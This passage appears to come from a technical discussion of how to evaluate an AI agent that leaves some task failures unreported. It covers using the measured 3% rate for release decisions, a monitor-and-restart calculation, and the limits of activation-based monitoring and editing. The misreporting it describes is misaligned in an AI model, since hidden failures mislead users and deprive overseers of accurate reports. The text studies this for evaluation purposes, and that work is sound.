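The rate is enough for most decisions about whether and how to release the agent. If the company allows at most 1% of failures to go unreported, the agent does not meet the limit, whatever causes the behaviour. The rate is also enough to choose between two models, estimate how many incidents the support staff should expect, or decide whether to require a separate program that shows users every test result.

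An evaluator can also use the rate and its spread across tasks to predict whether a simple remedy will work. Suppose a monitor detects every hidden failure and restarts the task. If all tasks had the same rate, the agent would hide a failure again in 3% of restarts. In the worked example, it does so in about 27%, because a task with one hidden failure tends to have more. Restarting would therefore reduce the overall rate from 3% to about 0.8%. This calculation requires no knowledge of the agent's activations.

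Other decisions require evidence about the internal state:

- **Monitoring activations:** Such a monitor is worth building only if it predicts which runs of a task will go wrong better than a program that reads the text.
- **Removing the mode by editing activations:** The evaluator needs to show that the edit reduces the behaviour in natural samples and does so for several kinds of task.
- **Making claims about untested prompts:** A lower rate on the old test prompts after retraining may mean that the mode now needs a more specific trigger. A shared internal state that researchers can measure and control in many contexts would provide some evidence about contexts they have not tested.
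- **Explaining why the agent does it:** The rate cannot show whether the agent is trying to deceive the user or has only learned to write confident summaries. Even an internal state that controls the behaviour would not settle this without evidence of what the state represents.

The internal-state question matters most when the measured rate is acceptable but the possible harm is severe and the tests cover few of the situations where people will use the model. If the measured rate is too high, the company can act on it while the research continues.
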